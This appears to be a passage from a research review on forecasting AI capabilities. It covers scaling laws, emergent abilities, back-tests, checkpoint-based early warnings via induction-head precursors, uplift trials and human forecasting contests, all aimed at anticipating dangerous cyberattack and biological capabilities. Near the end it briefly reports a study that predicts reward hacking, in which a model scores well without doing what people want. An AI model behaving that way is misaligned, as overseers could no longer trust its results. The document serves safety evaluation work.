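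A model's overall score can rise smoothly even if it learns individual tasks abruptly. If a suite has 100 tasks and the model learns each one at a different moment, the total score climbs steadily. A developer may then be able to predict how many tasks the target will solve but not which ones, which is a serious limitation if one task is much more dangerous than the rest. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale even when the average follows a smooth curve.

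The reverse can also happen: mixing easy and hard tasks can create an apparent threshold in the total score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points this out and recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, task subset or prompt changes, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied pass the metric and mechanism checks. Most of the jumps on the 2022 list have no identified mechanism.

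### Jumps that come from post-training

The early dispute was mostly about pre-trained models given a few examples in the prompt. But post-training can sharply change an ability without changing the model's size. Suppose a model is 80% reliable per step, and post-training trains it to detect a failed step and retry it once. Its reliability per step rises to 96%, and it completes the 20-step attack 44% of the time instead of 1%.

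Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, may be especially likely to produce sudden jumps in ability. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned to write programs for puzzles and for simulations of bouncing balls. The models made almost no progress for a long time, and then the share of problems they solved completely rose abruptly. This happened in models with 4 billion and 14 billion weights from two different developers. Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for partial solutions.

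Reinforcement learning gives another reason to expect abilities to appear suddenly. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and makes 100 attempts per training step, it earns a reward about once every 100 steps. Once it succeeds in 1% of attempts, it earns one reward per step on average and learns much faster. A smaller model may never get its first success, however long it trains, while a slightly better one improves quickly.

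Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can also unlock abilities that smaller models have but do not show when prompted. Snell and colleagues showed this in 2024, according to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026). If a small model scores zero on a task, a developer can therefore fine-tune it on similar tasks before drawing conclusions. If the score rises, the original zero was partly due to a failure to elicit the ability.

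DeepMind's paper notes that progress often looks continuous on benchmark averages, but that better scaffolding or post-training might produce larger jumps. It adds that a lab chooses when to deploy a new elicitation method. The developer therefore knows in advance when this kind of jump would happen, unlike a jump during pre-training, and can schedule a new round of tests.

### How much does a zero from a smaller model tell us?

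A small model's score of zero is evidence that the target will lack an ability only if the small model would probably score above zero when the target will have it. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the target will have the ability, and is sure that the small model would score zero if the target will lack it. Let q be the probability that the small model scores zero if the target will have the ability. By Bayes' theorem, a zero lowers the probability that the target will have the ability from 50% to q / (1 + q).

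| Small model, if the target will have the ability | Chance of a zero (q) | Probability for the target after a zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes 80% of steps, tested on 100 attacks | 31% | 24% |
| Completes 80% of steps, tested on 41 attacks | 62% | 38% |
| Completes 60% of steps, tested on 100 attacks | Over 99% | 50% |
| Comes from a size at which 30% of runs gain the ability | 70% | 41% |
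| Has a loss above the threshold, or lacks the necessary post-training | Nearly 100% | 50% |

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about an ability, smaller models of the same family are a good reference class, provided the developer scores individual steps or uses a very large test. A score of zero on the whole task is moderate evidence that the target model will also fail if it comes from a model one tenfold step below the target, but almost no evidence if it comes from a model two steps further down.

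If the ability appears only once loss falls below a threshold, a score of zero from a model that has not reached that threshold is not evidence about a target model that will. The developer should look for models with the target's expected loss, including older models and models of other sizes. If nobody has trained such a model, the developer has no suitable reference class, and adding more small models with higher losses will not provide one.

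Given the results of Zhao and colleagues, a developer needs several training runs at each model size, and the reference class should consist of runs rather than sizes. If an ability depends on post-training, the developer needs models that have had the same kind of post-training. The previous frontier generation may then be a better class than small pre-trained models from the target's own family.

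Some forecasters leave out low scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fit the formula −ln(accuracy) = A / C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. It has the same shape as the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues for answers in which every token must be right. When Krajewski and colleagues tested how well their formula extrapolates, they fitted it only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is sensible for curve fitting, but the method can't produce a forecast until some model can already do part of the task.

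## How well have small models predicted the abilities of large ones?

Researchers can back-test a forecasting method by fitting it only to small models and comparing its forecast with the scores of existing larger models. On common benchmarks, the best forecasts have been off by a few percent for models with up to about seven times more compute. Many other tasks have been much harder to predict, and hardly any of the evidence concerns dangerous capabilities.

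### Predicting the loss

A model's loss on ordinary text is easier to predict than its score on a task. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law for it, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors due to limited size and limited data. A developer trains small models with different N and D, fits the five constants, and then puts in the target model's N and D. The reference class is the model family, since the constants depend on the data and the method.

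If the developer splits extra compute optimally between weights and text, the distance to the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is training compute. With α and β both at 0.25, each tenfold increase in compute removes a quarter of the remaining distance. The earlier example used this rule with a floor of 1.7. Its three small models had losses of 2.60, 2.38 and 2.21, and the target's expected loss was 2.08.

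Many researchers have found such laws unreliable for small models. Lourie and colleagues blame poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers fix before training. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million, trying many random combinations of settings at each size. The share of combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. The middle columns of the table follow from these two shares.

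| Combinations tried per size | Chance that at least one is near the best, 4 million weights | Same, 134 million weights | Fitted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 28% | 73% | Absent |
| 16 | 73% | 99% | Not yet reliable |
| 64 | 99% | Over 99% | Visible but imprecise |
| 256 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Accurate |

With little tuning, the smallest models usually fall further short of their best performance than larger ones do. This tends to exaggerate the benefit of scale, so forecasts of a dangerous capability would err on the side of caution. Tuning the small models thoroughly is practical, because one training run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

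Tuning does not remove the problem of extrapolating far beyond the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. For example, one curve might have a floor of 1.7 and close a quarter of the remaining gap to it with each tenfold step, while another has a floor of 1.9 and closes a third. If both start at 2.60, they agree to within about 0.01 for all three small models in the example. At the target they give 2.08 and 2.11, and two tenfold steps beyond it they give 1.91 and 1.99.

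### From loss to a task score

A security decision depends on what the model can do, so the developer has to convert the loss into a task score. Developers usually do this in two stages, as Meta did for Llama 3.

1. Use the small models to predict the target's loss on the benchmark's correct answers from its compute.
2. Fit a second curve, often S-shaped, that relates this loss to the benchmark score, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

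When a forecast first predicts loss and then converts it to the percentage of tasks solved, the conversion can magnify an error in the predicted loss. Suppose the percentage of tasks solved is 100/(1 + e^(10(loss − 2.1))). A predicted loss of 2.08 then gives 55% and a predicted loss of 2.11 gives about 47.5%, so the choice between two nearly identical loss curves could determine whether the model is predicted to reach the 50% level at which the developer would strengthen security.

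Krajewski and colleagues fit the score directly to compute, without first predicting the loss, using the formula from the previous section, −ln(accuracy) = A/C^α. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights, fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct formula missed the true score by 2.0% on average, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. On ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, a two-stage curve fitted the small models better than one of the direct curves did but gave a worse forecast. So a close fit to the small models is weak evidence that the extrapolation will be right.

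The errors were larger on harder tests. Across twelve benchmarks, the direct formula was off by an average of 4.7% of the score. The error was 0.6% on easy science questions, 9.7% on mathematical word problems and 13.4% on a programming test. In percentage points, the error was 5.6 on the word problems but only 1.5 on the programming test, where scores were low.

For the developer's suite of 100 cyberattack tasks, this formula predicts that the target model will solve 35 and that a model with ten times its compute will solve 48. The doubling rule gave 48 and 96. Both formulas fit the small models' results well, so the developer has to ask which one has worked for similar tasks before.

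Krajewski and colleagues also predicted the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, with an error of about 8% on held-out cases. Because an attacker can try more than once, this measure is closer to what a defender needs to know than a single-attempt score, though writing short programs is very different from breaking into a network.

OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems did not always improve with scale. That is impressive, but it is a single success that the company chose to publish, so we can't infer from it how often such forecasts fail.

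### Why multiple-choice scores are harder

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step to find where predictability is lost. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks. The team included all three "mirage" authors.

1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of all the text it could produce.
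2. The evaluator divides this by the total probability of the listed options.
3. The model gets credit if the correct answer has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, the correlation between a question's result and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions after the first step. That share fell to 40% after the second step and further after the third.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40%. If the other three options get 20% each, the model is right, but if one of them gets all 60%, it is wrong. A larger model could give the correct answer 45% and still get the question wrong where the smaller model got it right, if the remaining 55% all went to one option. The Brier score is smoother than accuracy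 but has the same weakness, because it also depends on the wrong options.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts do not cancel out when averaged over many questions. Yet Krajewski and colleagues predicted total scores on six multiple-choice tests with errors below 4%. The two results are compatible if total scores can be predicted for slightly larger models in the same family even when results on individual questions cannot. This particular difficulty does not affect the developer's cyberattack suite, which requires a working attack rather than a choice from a list. It would matter for a multiple-choice test of knowledge about biological weapons, especially if a few questions were much more important than the rest.

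### Tasks that follow no regular curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models got larger, rose and then fell, were too noisy to show a pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues classified the curves after seeing all the models, so their 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. A forecaster with only the small models would also have to guess which kind of curve each task follows. The small errors that Krajewski and colleagues report come from popular benchmarks and from fits that exclude scores near chance. This selection probably leaves out many of the irregular cases.

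Research groups can also disagree about whether performance on the same task scales regularly. Of ten tasks that two groups both tested, three showed clearly different trends. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell with scale in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps because one group gave fewer answer options. On a test of yes/no questions, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer that trains only a few small models of similar size could easily make the same mistake.

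Even the text used to measure the loss affected the results. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on a reading test than models trained on another. When they measured the loss on computer code, the order reversed.

All of this evidence comes from two existing projects with fairly small models. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might remove some of the irregularity, and their later results on hyperparameters point to one such method. Until someone shows that this method works for task scores, a developer should check the shape of the curve for each task separately, using the same test set-up it will use for the target model.

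### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about the same if they had the same loss, but they trained all their models on the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied the training text as well as the models' design, size and training settings. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions.

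This relationship barely changed with model size or training settings, or between Llama, a standard transformer, and Mamba, which works quite differently. But changing the training text made a large difference. The table shows four of the models, each with about 420 million weights. C4 is a collection of ordinary web pages, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational ones.

| Model and training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
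| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages has a far lower loss on the test answers. On MMLU exam questions alone, its loss is 2.24, compared with 5.33 for the other model.

Equal loss defines a good reference class only among models trained on the same data. A developer seldom knows exactly what text a competitor used, so in practice the class is limited to its own model family, including checkpoints. Even its previous generation is excluded if the data have changed. This matters for dangerous capabilities because adding more biology papers or security code to the training text might hardly change the loss on general text.

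These results support a somewhat weaker claim than "equal abilities." Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, and some of their models never beat chance on ARC Challenge even though those models' losses followed the curve. Lourie and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on several simple tests followed one curve for two versions of the transformer trained on the same data. Neither group tested whether the rule holds after post-training.

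### Pooling models from many developers

A developer that uses only one model family may have just three to five models to fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 models from 21 families. Their method compares models by benchmark scores, so it needs no information about training data.

1. Collect every model's scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
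2. Reduce each model's scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture the most variation. Three numbers captured about 97% of it, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
3. Using the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the three numbers to the score on the task of interest.
4. Within the target's own family, extrapolate the three numbers from compute, and read the task score off the curve.

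The reference class is all models with a similar benchmark profile, whoever built them. Families differ only in how much compute they need to reach a given profile. As a simplified example, suppose a single number S summarizes the profile, and a fit to the pooled models gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = −4 + 1.2S, where p is the share of the 100 cyberattack tasks solved. The developer's small models have an S of 1.0, 1.7 and 2.4, which corresponds to about 6, 12 and 25 tasks. S rises by 0.7 from each model to the next, so the target is expected to have an S of 3.1 and solve about 43 tasks.

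Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations and tested them on 30 stronger ones. For two tasks on the 2022 list of emergent abilities, the forecasts were much closer than forecasts from compute alone. For two arithmetic tasks, they used a lower compute limit because too many of the 47 models already had nearly perfect scores. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. The forecasts held up well. This is better evidence than most back-tests provide, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that had not come out.

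They also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents. However, all these predictions used the stronger models' actual benchmark scores in place of step 4. The results therefore show that benchmarks that are easy to run can predict an existing model's score on a harder test. A developer whose model does not exist yet also has to forecast its benchmark scores, which adds an error that these results do not measure.

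Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first of the three numbers largely reflects model size. Kearns fitted a different statistical model to public leaderboard results, one that separates size from ability. It predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better. If Kearns is right, two models with similar profiles may be alike mainly in size, and the profile could miss the skills that matter for a particular danger. For instance, none of the benchmarks Ruan and colleagues started from measures skill at attacking computers.

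Pooling also mixes models from different years. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined how much this matters, using thousands of post-trained models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, which they treat as the score a developer can reach with good post-training. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

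On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A boundary set far too high would also come within two points, because 100% of the models would fall below it. The test does rule out boundaries that are much too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The average miss across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

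The highest mathematics score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising over a matter of months. For 10^24 operations, the current estimate is 54% on the hardest level of a set of competition problems. Models that had only been pre-trained scored close to the highest attainable level on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. Cyberattacks probably resemble mathematics in this respect, because they depend on long reasoning and tool use. If so, a reference class based on compute alone would quickly go out of date.

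Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both covered. A developer can therefore use the results to judge how well last year's boundary applies to this year's models of the same scale, but not how well it extends to larger ones.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

Most of these forecasts need small models that can already do part of the task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where every available model scores near chance. Fine-tuning on more examples made the ability appear in weaker models. Snell and colleagues used this trend to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

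1. Take checkpoints of a small model with different pre-training losses.
2. Fine-tune each of them on the task, using a few hundred examples in some runs and many more in others.
3. For each number of examples D, find the threshold, meaning the loss at which scores start to rise.
4. Fit the formula threshold = k(log D)^α + c, and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

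Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.43 with 10,000 examples, 2.34 with 1,000 and 2.25 with 100. Extending the pattern to ten examples gives 2.16. The strongest small model in the running example has a loss of 2.21, so it still scores at chance when prompted. The target's expected loss of 2.08 is below the threshold, so the developer would expect it to have the ability, although no model has shown it without fine-tuning.

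Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four benchmarks. They then left out the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could predict. It worked for models trained with up to 4.3 times more compute on MMLU and 3.9 times more on mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 times more on judging grammar and 1.9 times more on common-sense questions.

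An error of 0.1 would be large in practice, because in the example above it could move the threshold from 2.16 to 2.06, which the target would not reach. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to difficult programming problems that Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-weight model, which they estimated would take about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody has trained a model that large on the same data, so the forecast is unconfirmed.

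The method's reference class is again limited to models trained on the same data. Snell and colleagues used two versions of a model family that differ only in their training text, and the newer version learned the MMLU questions at a higher loss on the same general text. However, the method correctly predicted this difference using only the small models of each version.

A two- to fourfold lead in compute is smaller than the tenfold step in the running example, but it could still give a developer some time to prepare for a dangerous capability. The developer would need worked examples to train on, such as successful attacks, and would have to guard the fine-tuned models carefully because they would be more dangerous than the originals. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents do. A multi-step attack on a network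 is one such task.

### Predicting harm from older human trials

The back-tests above mostly concern exam questions, word problems and short programs. None covered predictions of whether a larger model would help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The tests of AI agents come closest, but they measured general usefulness. A developer can use the same methods to predict dangerous capabilities, but it cannot assume that the errors will also be only a few percent.

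*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes predicting harm itself with the regression described at the start of this report, which estimates a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as people's performance on a harmful task with the model's help divided by their performance without it, so a value of 1 means the model makes no difference. They suggest fitting a separate formula for each danger, for example with biology exams for biological weapons and tests of exploit-writing for cyberattacks. They intend the method for minor new versions of a model.

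Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the regression, and there is little data to fit it to. They list nine published evaluations of people using language models for harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and the largest reported sample was 100 participants in groups of 25. The tasks and scoring differ, so a developer could not simply combine the results. One evaluation of how well people could reconstruct a virus compared three models and found ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97. A regression with three benchmarks would normally fit three models perfectly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to the harm.

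The trials are also noisy. For help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a ratio of 2.1 in one report and 1.5 in a later one. And if people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that needs the closest scrutiny, but a linear regression cannot use one, so the developer would have to handle the most worrying cases separately.

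## Can checkpoints of the same training run give early warning?

Once the target model is in training, the developer can test its checkpoints, which are earlier versions of the same model. Each checkpoint has the same design, size and seed as the finished model and has been trained on the first part of the same text.

The checkpoint differs from the finished model in three ways. It has not been trained on the rest of the text, and some developers keep their best material, such as mathematics and code, for the end. It also comes before the final decay of the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. Lowering this rate towards the end of the run usually brings an extra drop in the loss. Finally, the checkpoint has had no post-training. In the running example, a straight line through the checkpoints' scores led to an estimate of 30 solved tasks, and all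 three differences are reasons to think this is too low.

### Which passages will a model memorise?

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compared checkpoints from the same training run with smaller models as predictors of which training passages a model would memorise. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduced the next 32 exactly. The target was the 12-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a public family of models trained on the same text in the same order.

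When a predictor had memorised a passage, the finished target had also memorised it 88% to 96% of the time. Predictors did worse on recall, the share of the target's memorised passages that they had also memorised.

| Predictor | Share of the target's training compute | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 55% |
| Checkpoint of the target | 16% | 50% |
| Finished model, 2.8 billion weights | 23% | 66% |
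| Checkpoint of the target | 30% | 58% |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 80% |
| Checkpoint of the target | 58% | 71% |
| Checkpoint of the target | 86% | 92% |

The comparison is rough, because the checkpoints' recall covers only the first 16% of the text, which even the earliest of them had read. In a direct comparison at equal compute, Biderman and colleagues found that unfinished larger models predicted better when the budget was below about 1% of the target's. From there to about 10% it made no difference, and above 10% the smallest model was best. (An earlier draft had reported much higher recall for checkpoints, because of an error in the code.)

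Reichenbach's rule would favour the checkpoint because it has more in common with the target, but the checkpoint was the worse predictor at the larger budgets. A developer that intends to train the target anyway gets its checkpoints without any extra training, so the comparison matters mainly before the run starts.

Low recall is the dangerous error, because the developer would finish training a model that leaks a passage the checkpoint could not reproduce. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive passages early in the training text, so that developers have a chance to spot memorization in the checkpoints.

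### A circuit that forms before the ability

If every checkpoint scores zero, there is no trend to extend, but something may already have changed inside the network. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with a simple copying ability. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared earlier in the text, the model should predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again.

Attention heads, the parts of a model that look back at earlier tokens, continue a repeated sequence in two stages. A previous-token head in one layer records, at each token, which token came before it. In a later layer, an induction head finds an earlier token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and raises the probability that this earlier token comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour. Because the second stage depends on the first, the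 previous-token head is a precursor of the ability.

Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The warning came when a first-layer head reached a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token. Howe counted the ability as present once the model predicted repeated text much better than new text on two tests in a row.

The alarms came in almost the same order as the runs gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the ability was already emerging, even though Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. The models' early, partial success at copying had almost no correlation with timing (−0.03).

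Howe used 15 of the runs to set a range of 300 steps around the forecast, and the other 15 all gained the ability within that range. All 30 runs gained it between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Always guessing step 6,525 would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps, so the alarm improved on a guess that was already fairly good.

Much of the timing depends on the settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads form:

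steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences per training step, and C is their length in tokens. When B doubles, the heads form after 23% fewer steps. Across different settings, the predicted and actual numbers of training tokens before the heads formed had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same prediction for every seed, and Howe's alarm explains the remaining differences.

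### Runs in which the ability cannot form

An early alarm is useless if it goes off in every run, so Howe measured false alarms on runs that could never gain the ability. Ten models trained on the same language without any repetition, so copying never helped them. Five more had only one layer and could not form the two-stage circuit. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

This test was easier than Howe had intended, because without repetition a previous-token head did not help the models predict, and they never formed one. Howe then designed a language meant to trigger false alarms, in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even if nothing repeats. In ten runs on this language where the model could not learn to copy, the simple alarm went off every time.

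The revised alarm fixed this by requiring two signals at the same test, the previous-token head and the first signs of copying in the model's output. It gave no false alarms in either language. It perfectly ranked ten trap-language runs that did gain the ability, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The combined alarm never went off on the 33 blocked runs, but by the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. At that rate, if one run in five gains the ability and the alarm never misses one, 74% of its alarms would be correct. For the simple alarm in the trap language, 20% would be correct, which is no better than having no alarm.

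A developer could build similar tests for cyberattacks by training small models on data without any exploit code. A circuit for tracking a program's memory might form before the ability to write exploits, but training on ordinary debugging may produce the same circuit in models that never learn to attack anything. Detecting the circuit could therefore be a false warning.

### Blind tests

Howe also published the forecasting rule before starting new runs, then scored it once.

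| What changed | Forecast | Runs inside the forecast range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step | 5 of 5 |

The rule changed before the third test because Howe had found that the fixed delay was partly luck. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a roughly constant point, 84% of the way to the ability appearing. If an ability were due on day 60 of a training run, the developer would get about nine days' notice.

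The third test was also easier to pass, because after an alarm at step 5,500 the new rule gives a range of 1,375 steps, compared with 300 under the old one. The five runs fell between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm's step, so a much narrower range would have worked.

These were tiny models, and researchers had known the ability's precursor for years. Researchers usually find a precursor by identifying the parts of a finished model that produce an ability, then looking for those parts in its earlier checkpoints. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. For a dangerous capability that no model has yet, there is no finished model to examine. If the previous generation has a weak form of the capability, the developer could look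 for a precursor there, but would be assuming that the new model learns it by the same route.

Looking for the precursor's own precursor may not gain more time. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, derived mathematically how a one-layer network learns to attend to the previous token. With the standard form of attention, this pattern appears abruptly once there is enough training data.

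Early warnings can also fail when the training method changes. Howe also studied 466 runs of small networks that memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later. A forecaster that combined several signals to avoid false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but zero on runs with a modified training method. A simpler signal kept working but was more prone to false alarms. A developer that changes its method between generations would therefore have to retest its alarm.

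### Why public checkpoints cannot test such forecasts

The original Pythia family has one run per setting. In the five Pythia models that Howe examined, copying appeared at the same point in training, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Such checkpoints can show that the precursor appears before the ability, as it did in these models and in two other public families, but they can't show whether the ability appears earlier when the precursor does.

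van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, partly filled this gap by training nine more seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million weights. The spacing of the checkpoints is still too wide. After step 512 the next one is at step 1,000, and copying appears between the two. If the ten seeds gained the ability anywhere from step 700 to step 900, they would all seem to gain it at the same time.

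The extra seeds include a few natural failures, in which small models never learned the repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues. Howe does not treat such runs as proper tests for false alarms, because the model might have learned the task with more training, which would have made an alarm correct.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, made forecasts from public checkpoints. In five Pythia models, induction heads formed at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head formed, close to Howe's figure of 1.19. Dong then used the 1.24 ratio, unchanged, to forecast when induction heads would form in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. But Dong had to estimate the formation steps by interpolating between checkpoints. Pythia models also form induction heads at such similar steps that a forecaster who repeated the step from the first five models might have done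 about as well.

### Continuing the score curve

Hu and colleagues (January 2026) tried a method that requires no knowledge of circuits. They trained a neural network on 9,504 score curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 training runs. The network takes a new model's scores from the first 20% of its run, along with the probabilities the model assigns to words in ordinary text, and predicts the remaining scores.

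The network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into a score, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves an unfair advantage by supplying the true future losses. The network's 80% ranges contained 78% of the actual scores. It also worked on models with up to 12 billion weights, although it was trained only on data from models with at most 1 billion. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the S-shaped curves.

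Many of these scores vary little, so a two-point error is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, while always guessing the average of the training runs gives an error of 3.9. The tasks were also all classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, which are very different from multi-step attacks.

The reference class here is other models' score curves, which suits abilities that earlier models gained in a similar way. If no model in the training data gained an ability, every curve for that ability is flat, and the network would probably predict that a new flat curve will stay flat.

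### From the last checkpoint to the deployed system

Howe's alarm and the network of Hu and colleagues both forecast pre-training, but users get a model that has also had post-training. The developer can reduce this gap by giving copies of its checkpoints a short round of post-training before testing them. Suppose the halfway checkpoint then solves 32 tasks instead of 20, and the three-quarter checkpoint solves 41 instead of 25. A straight line through the scores now reaches 50 tasks at the end of the run, the level at which the developer would strengthen security. Even this forecast may be too low, since the full post-training will be longer.

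Barez and colleagues describe a study that used signals from post-training checkpoints to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what people want. When given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, the predictor rated the first as riskier about 82% of the time. Forecasting a new ability during post-training may be harder than forecasting this kind of bad behaviour.

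Tools widen the gap, and outsiders can keep improving them after release. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's full skill at exploiting memory bugs appeared only with better scaffolding. A developer that had tested its checkpoints with simple tools would have missed most of that skill, even if it had forecast the final checkpoint's score perfectly.

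## How accurate have human forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Fitted curves were off by only a few percent on common benchmarks, but fitting them requires test results from smaller models or checkpoints. Researchers have asked people to forecast what AI will do years ahead or how much it will help people cause harm, and the dates for many of these forecasts have now passed. Forecasters also rely on past cases, such as a benchmark's earlier scores, but they seldom say which ones.

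### Mathematics and exam benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
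| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave almost no probability to a MATH score as high as 50.3%. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began and stayed at about 7% until Google's Minerva model raised it to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

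Forecasters had hardly any trend in MATH scores to extend. One commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only published scores at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and suggested using a different reference class, namely how scores on other new benchmarks had changed after their release. On one, Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter chose that example with hindsight, but a forecaster who had looked at such cases would probably have given a wider range.

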